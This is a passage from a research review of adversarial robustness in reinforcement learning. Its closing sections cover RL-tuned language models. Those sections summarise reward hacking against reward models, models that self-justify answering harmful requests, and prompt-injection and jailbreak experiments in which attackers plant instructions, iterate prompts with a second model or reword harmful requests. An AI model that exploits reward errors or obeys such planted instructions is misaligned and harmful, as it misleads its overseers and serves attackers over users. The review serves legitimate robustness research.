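For the ten robots, the penalty added only 3% to the training time, while the fastest rival took two and a half times as long as MIR3. On the small StarCraft map, MIR3 was little faster than its rivals. With MADDPG, it beat ERNIE by 0.09 seconds, which is less than the reported variation of about 0.15 seconds. On a larger map, with nine marines against eight, the penalty added 55% to MADDPG's training time in the published version.

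The other drawback is having to find the right penalty weight λ, which Li and colleagues chose by comparing performance with and without an attacker. They tried values from 0 to 1 on the four-against-three map with MADDPG. Small weights improved robustness and slightly raised routine performance. The best value, 5×10⁻⁴, was also the highest they tried before performance collapsed, as described earlier. They used 10⁻⁴ for StarCraft with QMIX and 5×10⁻⁵ for the gathering robots. A designer therefore can't assume that a value from one task will suit another, and setting λ too high may leave the policy unable to do the task.

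### Were the training attackers too weak?

Surprisingly, a method trained without attacks beat methods trained against them. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the other methods were trained against weak attackers. They found that each of these methods did well against the attackers from its training but badly against the new attackers used in the test.

M3DDPG's training settings support this explanation. Li and colleagues found that large perturbations made cooperative training impossible, so they used the largest strength that still worked, 0.003 in StarCraft and 0.001 in the gathering task. In StarCraft, this slightly altered the probabilities of the soldiers' actions, whereas the attacker in the test chose every action of one soldier. Because M3DDPG trained for a different and much milder threat, its failure is weak evidence about training directly against takeovers.

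ROM-Q is the fairer comparison because it trained against takeovers. Li and colleagues suggest that it had too many scenarios to explore. That is plausible for large teams, but on the four-against-three map there are only four ways to take over one soldier. If ROM-Q's attackers were weak even on that map, exponential growth in the number of scenarios can't be the reason.

ROM-Q's attackers may instead have been strong, but its teams learned to resist only those attackers, as Gleave and colleagues' retrained victims did. To tell the two explanations apart, one could run ROM-Q's training attackers against an ordinary team; if they do great damage, they were not weak. The most direct test would be to retrain ROM-Q with stronger or more varied attackers and see whether it then performs as well as MIR3.

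*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods that try to add this variety. RARL trains against an attacker tailored to the current policy. RAP chooses at random from a group of attackers so that the policy doesn't overfit to one, and ROMANCE extends RAP to a diverse set of attackers that force bad actions. The MIR3 experiments did not compare it with any of these three methods.

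### Does adversarial training protect against other attacks?

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large comparison of adversarially trained teams. Its own method, IBAL, uses mutual information in almost the opposite way from MIR3. MIR3 penalises a policy for using information, while IBAL's attacker removes information about teammates so that the policy learns to manage without it.

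At the start of each training episode, IBAL splits the team at random into two groups. It sets to zero the parts of each soldier's observation that carry the most information about the other group. It also replaces some soldiers' actions with those that reveal least about what the other group is doing, which often means retreating. The upper limit on how often this happens rises by a tenth whenever the team wins at least 80% of the time. The increase is gradual because an attacker can be too strong for the policy to learn anything.

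Lee and colleagues tested IBAL and eight other versions of QMIX on six StarCraft maps, with five random seeds. The test attacks worked as follows:

- The random attack added slight noise to one soldier's observation and sometimes forced a random action.
- FGSM is the one-step gradient attack on observations.
- EGA forces actions with a low estimated value at critical moments.
- Wolfpack attacks one soldier and then others, such as those whose behaviour changes most in response.
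- The interaction-breaking attack is the one IBAL trains against.

The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over the six maps, for six of the nine versions.

| Trained against | No attack | Random | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97 | 72 | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 |
| FGSM | 97 | 84 | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 |
| A learned observation attacker | 97 | 81 | 91 | 68 | 63 | 11 |
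| EGA (ROMANCE) | 98 | 83 | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 98 | 85 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 |
| Interaction-breaking (IBAL) | 99 | 89 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

Adversarial training carried over unevenly to other attacks. Teams trained against Wolfpack, which changes actions, also won more often when FGSM altered their observations. Teams trained on altered observations gained almost nothing against EGA. All these teams resisted random disturbances better than ordinarily trained teams, contrary to Li and colleagues' finding that worst-case training hardly helps with everyday faults. But the noise here was milder and affected only one soldier at a time.

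A defence can fail badly against attacks it wasn't trained on. The team trained against Wolfpack won 92% of battles against that attack but 14% against the interaction-breaking one (last column). IBAL won 86% against the interaction-breaking attack, but it had trained against that kind of attack, so its results against the other attacks are better evidence of general protection. The teams trained on FGSM and Wolfpack each did better than IBAL against the attack they had trained against.

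IBAL also shows that a team can prepare for attacks and still cooperate well. On three less predictable StarCraft maps, it won more battles than ordinary QMIX when it was not under attack, for example 78% against 61% on one of them. The size of the group that the attacker can control needs tuning, because training suffers when it is too large.

These results don't show how MIR3 compares with the newer methods. Lee and colleagues cite MIR3 but leave it out of their comparison. They also generated their test attacks from new random seeds, whereas Li and colleagues trained a new attacker against each frozen team. IBAL might do worse under that protocol. Both studies tested ERNIE, but on different maps and against different attacks, so its results can't be used to compare MIR3 with the newer methods.

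### Missing, weakened and unfamiliar teammates

Lee and colleagues also removed one soldier at random without adding a replacement. The table gives the percentage of battles won on four of the maps.

| Map | Ordinary QMIX | Best rival | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| 8 marines against 8 | 13 | 25 | 87 |
| 5 mixed soldiers against 5 | 0 | 8 | 82 |
| 9 mixed soldiers against 9 | 81 | 88 | 99 |

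With eight marines, IBAL's team could thus usually win one soldier short, which required the others to adapt to the loss. Lee and colleagues saw healthier soldiers step forward to protect weakened ones, for example. But a missing soldier is easier to deal with than a hostile one. This test also resembles IBAL's training, in which the team often fought without information about some of its members and so got practice at fighting without them.

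Weaker marines differ more from what IBAL trained on. When every marine on the eight-against-eight map started with 15% less health, IBAL won 90% of battles, compared with 71% for the best rival and 53% for ordinary QMIX. With 20% less health, IBAL's win rate fell to 20%, and no other team won more than 2%.

A mutual information penalty can also help with unfamiliar teams. Ye and Lu (2023), in *Mutual-Information Regularized Multi-Agent Policy Iteration*, use one to stop each agent from relying too heavily on information about its team. Their penalty is narrower than MIR3's, which covers everything in an agent's history, including what it knows about enemies. In their method, MIPI, the policy and its average behaviour depend on each other, so they first fix the average and prove that the policy then converges to the best one. In practice, they estimate the average using an imagined distribution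 of team compositions.

Ye and Lu report that the agents worked well in team compositions they hadn't trained with. This supports the idea that depending less on particular teammates makes a policy more adaptable. The new teammates were cooperative, though, so the result doesn't show that the agents could resist a traitor.

### Does robustness to one threat predict robustness to another?

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined this question on a much larger scale in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Simin Li also led the MIR3 study, so the two aren't independent, and the larger study doesn't test MIR3. The researchers trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a related method for teams whose members differ. The 18 tasks included controlling pairs of robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic lights and the voltage of a power grid.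 The researchers report 82,620 experiments, counting each trained team once for each of 27 evaluation conditions.

The attacks disturbed observations, actions or the environment in 13 ways. Some affected every agent slightly, and others affected one agent more strongly. Even the stronger attacks on actions gave the attacker only a 20% share in one agent's choices, so they were much milder than the takeovers in the MIR3 tests.

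Teams that did well in routine conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the damage increased. Robustness to one kind of disturbance also poorly predicted robustness to another. In Li, Mao and colleagues' statistical test, correlations were lower between disturbances to observations, actions and the environment than within each of these groups, though this does not show that the groups are "uncorrelated", as they claim. They found a similar difference between attacks on one agent and attacks on the whole team, which helps explain why M3DDPG did badly against takeovers.

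Most of these teams had no special defence, so the study mainly shows how robustness varies among ordinary policies. More exploration improved performance both with and without disturbances, and for MAPPO and HAPPO this meant a stronger entropy bonus, which is a regulariser. This agrees with the single-robot experiments, in which an entropy bonus matched the adversarial methods PR-MDP and NR-MDP when the robot's mass changed.

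Choosing the best training settings for each task raised average robustness by 35% without any new defence. Applying those settings to ERNIE raised its robustness by 66%. Part of these gains may come from selection, because the researchers used scores under disturbance to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. Even so, the result makes MIR3's comparison less certain. Li and colleagues gave all the methods the same basic settings, which is fair in one sense, but a rival such as ERNIE might have done much better with settings chosen for it.

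### Using both approaches

A developer could combine MIR3 with IBAL, since MIR3 changes the reward and IBAL changes what the agents observe and do during training. Both already work with QMIX and MAPPO. In the robot and gate example, routine training gives the robot no reason to learn to take over from an idle teammate. IBAL's disruptions could provide that reason, while a moderate MIR3 penalty could discourage reactions that bring no benefit.

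Both methods reduce an agent's dependence on its teammates, so combining them could also reduce it too much. Robots carrying a beam together might then drop it. A developer would have to retune the penalty under IBAL's attacks, since a value that works in routine training may be too high when the agents already have less information.

The FGSM and Wolfpack results favor training directly against the attack when there is a single known threat. When the threat is unknown, IBAL's broad disruption has protected against more kinds of attack than training on one specific attack. MIR3 is most attractive when running an attacker during training would take a lot of computation, as it did for the ten robots.

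## Can smooth policies withstand altered observations without seeing any?

A smooth policy takes similar actions after similar observations, so a slight alteration to an observation can shift the action only slightly, even if a skilled attacker chooses it. Designers can build smoothness into a network or train for it without showing the policy any attacks. On four Atari games, at least 99.69% of one smooth policy's actions were guaranteed to stay the same when each pixel changed by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. Guaranteeing the return is much harder, and smoothness can reduce reward where the best action changes abruptly.

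### A limit for every pair of observations

The Lipschitz constant of a policy network f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of observations x and x′. The double bars measure the size of a change, for example as the largest change in any single number. If L is 10, an attacker who shifts the observation by 0.05 can move the action by at most 0.5. If L is 1, the action can move by at most 0.05. The attacker's skill and aims make no difference, because the inequality covers every observation within reach. Differential privacy also covers every pair, but it restricts ratios of probabilities instead of distances between actions.

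### From a changed action to a lost return

When a policy picks at random from a list of actions, an altered observation shifts its action probabilities. Let L limit the sum of these shifts, and let every reward lie between −1 and 1. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, prove that an attacker who changes each observation by up to ε can then lower the return by at most

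2Lε/(1 − γ)².

This holds in any environment and for any sequence of alterations. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the steps at which the attacker can interfere, and the other accounts for the reward that a wrong choice can lose afterwards.

Schott and colleagues point out that the effects of attacks on reinforcement learning compound over time steps, unlike those of attacks in supervised learning. If an attacker has a 1% chance of changing the policy's choice at each step, and a single wrong choice ends all further reward, the policy loses on average about 5% of its total reward over 10 steps, 37% over 100 and 90% over 1,000.

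Deterministic policies need a different argument, because even a slight change of action moves all the probability from one action to another. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, assume that the environment is smooth too. Let L_r and L_P limit how fast the reward and the next-state probabilities change with the action, and let R_max be the highest reward per step. The loss is then at most

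[ L_r + γ·R_max·L_P/(1 − γ) ]·Lε/(1 − γ).

The table gives this bound for L_r = 0.1, L_P = 0.01, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.05.

| | L = 10 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the action | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Largest loss with γ = 0.9 (highest return 10) | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Largest loss with γ = 0.99 (highest return 100) | 54.5 | 5.45 |

With L = 10, the share of the return at risk rises from under a tenth to more than half as the task gets ten times longer.

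### Limits on each layer

Computing a deep network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers use an upper bound. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then usually applies a simple function that never increases distances. A layer's largest stretch factor is the most its weights can multiply a distance, and the product of these factors across layers is an upper bound for the whole network. For example, three layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 8. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the layer's largest stretch factor, which reduces that factor to 1.

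The product is often much higher than the true constant, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, showed how this gap hurts performance in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. They compared spectral normalisation with Cayley layers, which preserve distances in every direction, and Sandwich layers, each of which can stretch distances as long as the whole network stays within its limit. The attack size in the table is the Euclidean length of the change to the image.

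| Network | Limit on L | Score without attack | Smallest attack that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |

When the Lipschitz constant was limited to 20, networks with spectral normalisation had an estimated constant of only about 6 and never learned to win. The Sandwich network withstood attacks ten times as large as the unconstrained network did, and played almost as well as that network when neither was attacked. The attack sizes come from a gradient search, which may have missed smaller successful attacks.

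Wu and colleagues give each layer an adjustable cap and penalise the network only when the product of the caps exceeds a target. They tested this on behaviour cloning, in which a policy copies an expert's recorded actions instead of learning from reward. With observation errors of up to 0.03, the smooth policy for a simulated humanoid earned 3,548 under the worst attack tested, compared with 2,348 for an ordinary copy and 2,430 for one smoothed against an attacker during training. Across four tasks, smoothing reduced the return without an attack by at most about 2%.

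The gain on Hopper, the one-legged robot, was small, from 889 to 1,094. The target constant was 50, so the guarantee allowed an error of 0.03 to move a motor command by 1.5, although commands only range from −1 to 1. The guarantee is therefore too loose to explain much of the improvement.

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* that removing weights from a network, by setting them to zero, also never raises the bound on its Lipschitz constant computed from the layers' norms. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because the true Lipschitz constant can rise while the bound falls. Suppose two identical units feed the output with weights of 5 and −5, so they cancel and the output never changes. Deleting one of these weights lowers the bound from 10 to 7.1 but raises the true constant from 0 to 5.

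In their experiments, moderate pruning raised robust performance to 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned network, although most of these policies were also trained with a penalty based on worst-case observations. The gains were smaller against attacks that targeted low-value states, and robustness on Walker collapsed once more than half the weights were pruned.

### A certified result on Atari

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji et al., 2023) certifies individual decisions. Its method, SortRL, gives each action a score and picks the highest. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so if no pixel changes by more than ε, no score does either. An attacker can at most lower the top score by ε and raise the runner-up by ε, so the choice is safe whenever the gap between them is larger than 2ε. With scores of 0.50 and 0.48, no change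 below 0.01 per pixel, or about 2.5/255, can alter the decision.

The limit comes from the network's construction. Each unit adds learned offsets to its inputs, takes the absolute values, sorts them and computes a weighted sum with fixed weights that add up to at most 1. None of these steps can increase the largest difference between two inputs, so the limit holds whatever offsets are learned.

SortRL's training involves no attacks. An ordinary policy first learns the game, then plays it to produce 100,000 frames labelled with its actions. The SortRL network learns to copy those actions through policy distillation. Where its action already matches the ordinary policy's, training also widens the gap between its two highest action scores. The best competing methods in the table prepare their policies for altered observations during training.

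| Game | Certified actions at 1/255 | Return without attack | Return at 5/255 | Best rival at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 99.94% | 33.9 | 33.9 | 29.1 |
| Road Runner | 99.98% | 43,697 | 40,905 | 31,545 |
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Bank Heist | 99.69% | 1,324 | 1,318 | 1,183 |

An ordinary deep Q-network scored zero on Road Runner when its observations were altered by just 1/255. This is strong evidence that a policy can withstand altered observations it never saw in training, and do so better than policies that trained on them.

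However, the certificate covers decisions at 1/255, while the returns at 5/255 were measured under a ten-step gradient attack, and stronger attacks may exist. In Bank Heist, about three in every thousand decisions had no certificate. An attacker could use one of them to steer the game into unfamiliar situations, where the certified share might be lower. Nie and colleagues also chose a network suited to small changes in every pixel, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a large change in a few pixels.

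Some certificates apply to a different policy from the one in use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing. It certifies a smoothed policy, which chooses an action by combining the original policy's responses to many noisy copies of an observation, but the agents run the original policy, which has no certificate.

### Distillation with a slope penalty

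*Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Ong and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used distillation without a specially built network. Its loss has two parts. The first part raises the probability of the teacher's action and spreads the rest evenly over the other actions, which widens its lead over the next most probable action. If the teacher's action has probability 0.7, its lead is 0.4 when one of three alternatives takes the other 0.3, but 0.6 when each gets 0.1. The second part penalises the slope of the first part with respect to the observation, so that a small alteration has less effect.

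Qu and colleagues say that minimising both parts guarantees better robustness, but their proof treats the network as linear around each observation and assumes that the resulting error is negligible. A network can be flat at every training frame but steep nearby. Korshunova and colleagues also found, with bottleneck classifiers, that flatness can hide successful attacks from a gradient search, and all the attacks Qu and colleagues tested used gradients.

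Against those attacks, the policies lost almost none of their score at 1/255. On Bank Heist they scored 1,617 without an attack and 1,621 with one, compared with 1,235 and 1,232 for the best adversarially trained rival. Part of that lead probably came from a stronger teacher algorithm. On Road Runner the policies scored 29,252 without an attack, far below the rival's 44,638.

### ERNIE and the border of adversarial training

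Bukharin and colleagues also prove that a smooth policy can earn a near-optimal return, assuming that small differences between states change rewards and transition probabilities only slightly. Under this assumption, the value Q(s, a) varies smoothly with the state, so a policy that picks actions by a softmax over these values is smooth too. For n actions and any η > 0, some policy falls short of the best return by at most 2η/(1 − γ) and has a Lipschitz constant of at most n·log n·L_Q/η, where L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of Q. Halving the permitted shortfall therefore doubles the bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant.

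Together, the two theorems guarantee very little. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and L_Q = 1, the highest possible return is 10. Giving up at most 1 of that return allows a constant of 27.7. For an observation error of 0.05, the first theorem's bound on the loss is then 277, far more than the highest possible return. Even with the best choice of η, keeping the combined loss below 1 requires errors smaller than about 0.00005. The requirement is stricter for teams, because ten agents that each have a constant of L can have a joint constant of 10L.

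Their method, ERNIE, is the smoothness penalty that did worse than MIR3 in the StarCraft tests. For each observation o, it adds to the loss

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( π(o + δ), π(o) ),

where D measures the difference between the two responses. Several steps of gradient ascent search for the worst δ at every update. The agents never act on the altered observations, but the loss includes an attack specified in advance, as it does in Liang and colleagues' method. Bukharin and colleagues themselves call this adversarial training. The simulated attacker has a narrower aim than a real one, since it tries to change the action whether or not the change costs reward.

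In one experiment, four agents learned to control traffic lights on a two-by-two grid. ERNIE's agents performed better than ordinary ones with noisy observations, different car speeds and new road layouts. When random noise replaced the search for the worst δ, the agents still handled noisy observations well but did badly when the cars' speed changed.

### Entropy and noisy sensors

An entropy bonus may make a policy smoother as a side effect. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues trained PPO policies to control two chaotic systems, the three-variable Lorenz system and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a changing wave pattern. Tiny differences grow quickly in such systems. They trained ten policies at each of five levels of the bonus, including zero, without observation noise. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies finished with the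 same objective.

The researchers then added random Gaussian noise to the observations and measured the relative rise in cost, so a rise from 100 to 120 counts as 0.2. Moderate entropy made policies for both systems more robust. Robustness kept improving as the bonus grew for Lorenz, but for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky it declined past a threshold, especially at the highest level.

The product of the layers' norms followed the same pattern, falling as entropy rose for Lorenz but falling and then rising again for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky. This fits the idea that entropy helps by making the network smoother. However, the product is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the study shows only a correlation. The study also tested only random noise, not attacks.

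### Where the best action changes abruptly

Suppose a car has to steer around a tree, fully left (−1) if it is left of centre and fully right (1) if it is right of centre. If the policy's Lipschitz constant is 10 per metre, the steering needs at least 20 centimetres of sideways distance to go from one extreme to the other, and if the constant is 1 per metre, it needs at least two metres. In between, the car turns too little, and at the centre it drives straight into the tree. A policy that picks a direction at random can have smooth probabilities and still avoid the tree, provided it sticks to its choice.

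Swinging up a pendulum poses a similar problem, because the best policy abruptly reverses the motor. Barbara and colleagues found that, without an attack, limiting the network's Lipschitz constant to 4 barely lowered the return, from −153 to −157. Under a small attack designed to lower the return, only the limited policy kept the pendulum upright. Tightening the limit to 3 harmed performance, probably because no network that smooth can do the task well.

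The same difficulty limits certification. SortRL's scores change continuously, so there must be a tie somewhere between an observation where the policy picks left and one where it picks right, and decisions near that tie can't be certified. A high share of decisions on Atari were certified because few frames in those games fell close to a tie. On two classic control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and landing on the moon, SortRL lost some return when observations were unaltered.

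Bukharin and colleagues reply that policies relying on abrupt switches are usually fragile, so a smooth policy may earn more reward when observations are unreliable. They add that many environments change abruptly in only a few states, such as when a lander touches down on the moon.

A local penalty smooths the policy only around the observations it receives. This leaves more room for abrupt switches but gives up the guarantee for every pair of observations. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, argue that the original version of this penalty smoothed too little, and they correct three faults in it. With the corrected penalty, a real four-legged robot moved smoothly, used energy efficiently and coped with sudden changes in its target speed, though these changes were not attacks.

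## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning resist attacks they were not trained on?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to tune large language models, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. This penalty limits the harm from some errors in the reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist a hostile prompt. In tests, ordinary reinforcement learning on maths and code left some models about as willing to answer harmful requests as before and made others more willing. Longer reasoning protects against some attacks, though part of that protection may depend on earlier training against attacks.

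### A policy over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. The dynamics are simple because each action adds a token to the end of the text. Attackers usually act through the text the model reads. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a prompt injection hides instructions in a document or web page that the model processes.

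In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Training then maximises

E_π[r] − β·D(π‖π0),

where r is the reward model's score and π0 is the reference model, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The reference model is an action prior, like the controllers that engineers supply for robots, but it has no worst-case guarantee of its own. For tasks such as maths, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model.

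The divergence between two models over whole responses is the sum of their expected divergences at each token. A whole response can therefore be treated as a single action, which makes each prompt a bandit problem with a huge number of arms.

### What the penalty protects

The reward duality applies directly to this bandit. Suppose β = 0.1 and the tuned model gives a certain answer 100 times as often as the reference model. The worst-case adversary then cuts the reward for that answer by 0.1·log 100, or about 0.46, and raises the reward for answers that tuning has made less frequent.

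A hostile prompt changes the state instead of the reward. As with the mark on the wall, a penalty averaged over the training prompts does not limit how the model responds to other prompts. Even a limit for every prompt would only keep the model close to the reference model, which may be easy to attack. If the reference model answers a harmful request 90% of the time, cutting that to 1% requires a divergence of at least 2.2 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty then reduces the reward for learning to refuse by at least 0.22.

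### When reward errors have heavy tails

Write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The inequality behind the duality also covers errors outside its uncertainty set, at the price of an extra term:

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − β·D(π‖π0) − β·log E_π0[exp(X/β)].

This holds for any positive β. If the errors in measured reward on the reference model's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the last term is 1/(2β). With the best choice of β, the measured reward overstates the true value by at most √(2D) on average. This bound is 2 for a policy 2 nats from the reference model and 4 for one 8 nats away.

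The bound is useless if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, because the average of exp(X/β) is then infinite for every β. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty itself fails in this case. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high measured reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from that model.

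The construction makes responses with a measured reward above a threshold t more frequent. Suppose a share 1/t² of the reference model's responses score above t, which is one in 100 million for t = 10,000. Raising that share to one in a thousand adds about 20 to the average reward, while the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01 nats. If t is a million and the share is raised to one in 100,000, the gain is still 20 but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If the original share were e^(−t), raising it to one in a thousand at t = 10,000 would add only 10 to the average reward and produce a divergence of about 10 nats. When the true value has light tails, a policy within about 0.01 nats of the reference model can't have a noticeably higher true value, so the gain in measured reward is almost entirely error.

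The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the best penalised policy's average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. That policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), where the reward U is the sum of the true value V and the error X. This factor equals exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), so the policy favours good responses as well as overrated ones.

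Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked light-tailed, and so did most of the results for random token strings. A gradient search for high-scoring text found only extremely improbable strings. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Rewards for text of limited length can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because there are only finitely many such texts, but they can behave as if they were over the range that matters.

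Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Earlier research had found that optimising too hard against a reward model lowers true performance, which wouldn't happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### Giving the reward model less to exploit

During RLHF, the policy's own training pushes it toward responses that the reward model overrates. This is known as reward hacking, and it often produces long, repetitive or overcautious text. *InfoRM* (2024) applied an information bottleneck to the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences, such as a response's length when length is irrelevant.

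Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, add a penalty called IBL, which discourages responses whose compressed representations lie far from those of the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. It restricts the policy's wording less than a KL penalty on every token does. They trained four language models and used GPT-4 to compare the responses. The table shows, for three of the models, how often the bottleneck method won and lost against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

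| Language model | Helpfulness, bottleneck only | Harmlessness, bottleneck only | Harmlessness, bottleneck with IBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% won, 9.1% lost | 37.6% won, 32.9% lost | 45.2% won, 20.2% lost |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% won, 14.7% lost | 29.7% won, 37.8% lost | 33.9% won, 27.1% lost |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% won, 12.1% lost | 25.1% won, 27.3% lost | 42.1% won, 18.8% lost |

The bottleneck alone did much better on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it lost more often than it won with two of the three models. Its harmlessness results also declined late in training, which suggests some remaining reward hacking. IBL largely corrected this.

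Reinforcement learning adaptively searches for the reward model's mistakes, so these experiments test the reward model fairly hard. They don't test the finished language model in the same way, because the prompts were fixed and no attacker adapted to that model.

Later reward models have improved on these results. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), InfoRM rejected flattering but wrong answers more reliably than an ordinary reward model, and a newer information-theoretic method did better still. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports a reward model that is less sensitive to length and flattery.

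### Harmful requests after ordinary training

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, gave 1,418 harmful requests to models before and after reinforcement learning on maths or code with automatically checked answers. Average harmfulness, scored from 0 to 4, fell by only 0.02, and the share of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points. In two models trained instead to imitate worked solutions, average harmfulness rose by 0.83 points and the share of harmful responses rose by 25 percentage points.

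A model can remain as safe as it was before reinforcement learning without being robust. On the largest set of requests, one maths model gave harmful responses 63% of the time before reinforcement learning and 53% afterward. The requests were also plain, with no attacker searching for wording that would work.

Cho and colleagues mainly credit the automatically checked reward, which they expect to have little to do with safety. They also credit the KL penalty. They prove that the best penalised policy is exactly as safe as the reference model if, among the reference model's possible responses to a prompt, success at the task is independent of safety. Without independence, their bound on the change in safety can be uninformative. For example, if the reference model solves a problem one time in five and the tuned model always solves it, the bound on the change in the probability of a safe response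 is 2, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

The penalty was also too weak to explain much. Cho and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.0001 or 0.001 for the models they trained themselves. At the lower value, a divergence of 100 nats subtracts 0.01 from the reward, while a correct answer adds 1. The theorem also assumes that training has found the best policy for the given prompt, but the training prompts contained maths problems, not harmful requests.

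Other models fared worse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained on harmless reasoning problems, some by reinforcement learning alone, justified answering harmful requests, for instance by assuming that the user was just curious. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that reasoning models were generally more vulnerable to jailbreaks than their instruction-tuned counterparts. The difference may come from the training data or the starting model. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) points out that research on training with checked answers has paid little attention to changes in the prompt.

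*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) tested altered actions instead, by blocking the tokens a model preferred while it solved school maths problems. Before instruction tuning, Gemma-3-12B solved 25% of the problems it could normally solve, even at the mildest setting. After tuning, it solved 90%. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 8% to 48%, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 15%. Instruction tuning usually includes imitation as well as reinforcement learning, so the gains can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

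### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. Some attacks filled the passage with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a second language model to revise the attack up to 25 times. A third kind optimised the target model's input vectors directly, which requires access to its weights. In many cases the attacks' success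 rate fell towards zero as the target model reasoned more. Instructions hidden in web pages also became much less effective.

Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at all three levels in between. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

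Longer reasoning didn't help when attackers reworded a harmful request to hide its purpose. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, since a general answer to an innocent-sounding question may not break any. Attacks on the input vectors also succeeded almost every time when the attacker could change enough of the vectors by any amount. Another attack got o1-mini to reason less, which made it more vulnerable. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases.

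In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. Raising the limit hardly changed how often any of the models refused harmful requests.

The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues counted harmful content in the reasoning itself. By that measure, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. Each extra token is another chance to write something harmful, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 per token becomes 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Harmful reasoning matters if an attacker can read it, or if the model calls outside tools while it reasons.

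### Reasoning on top of adversarial training

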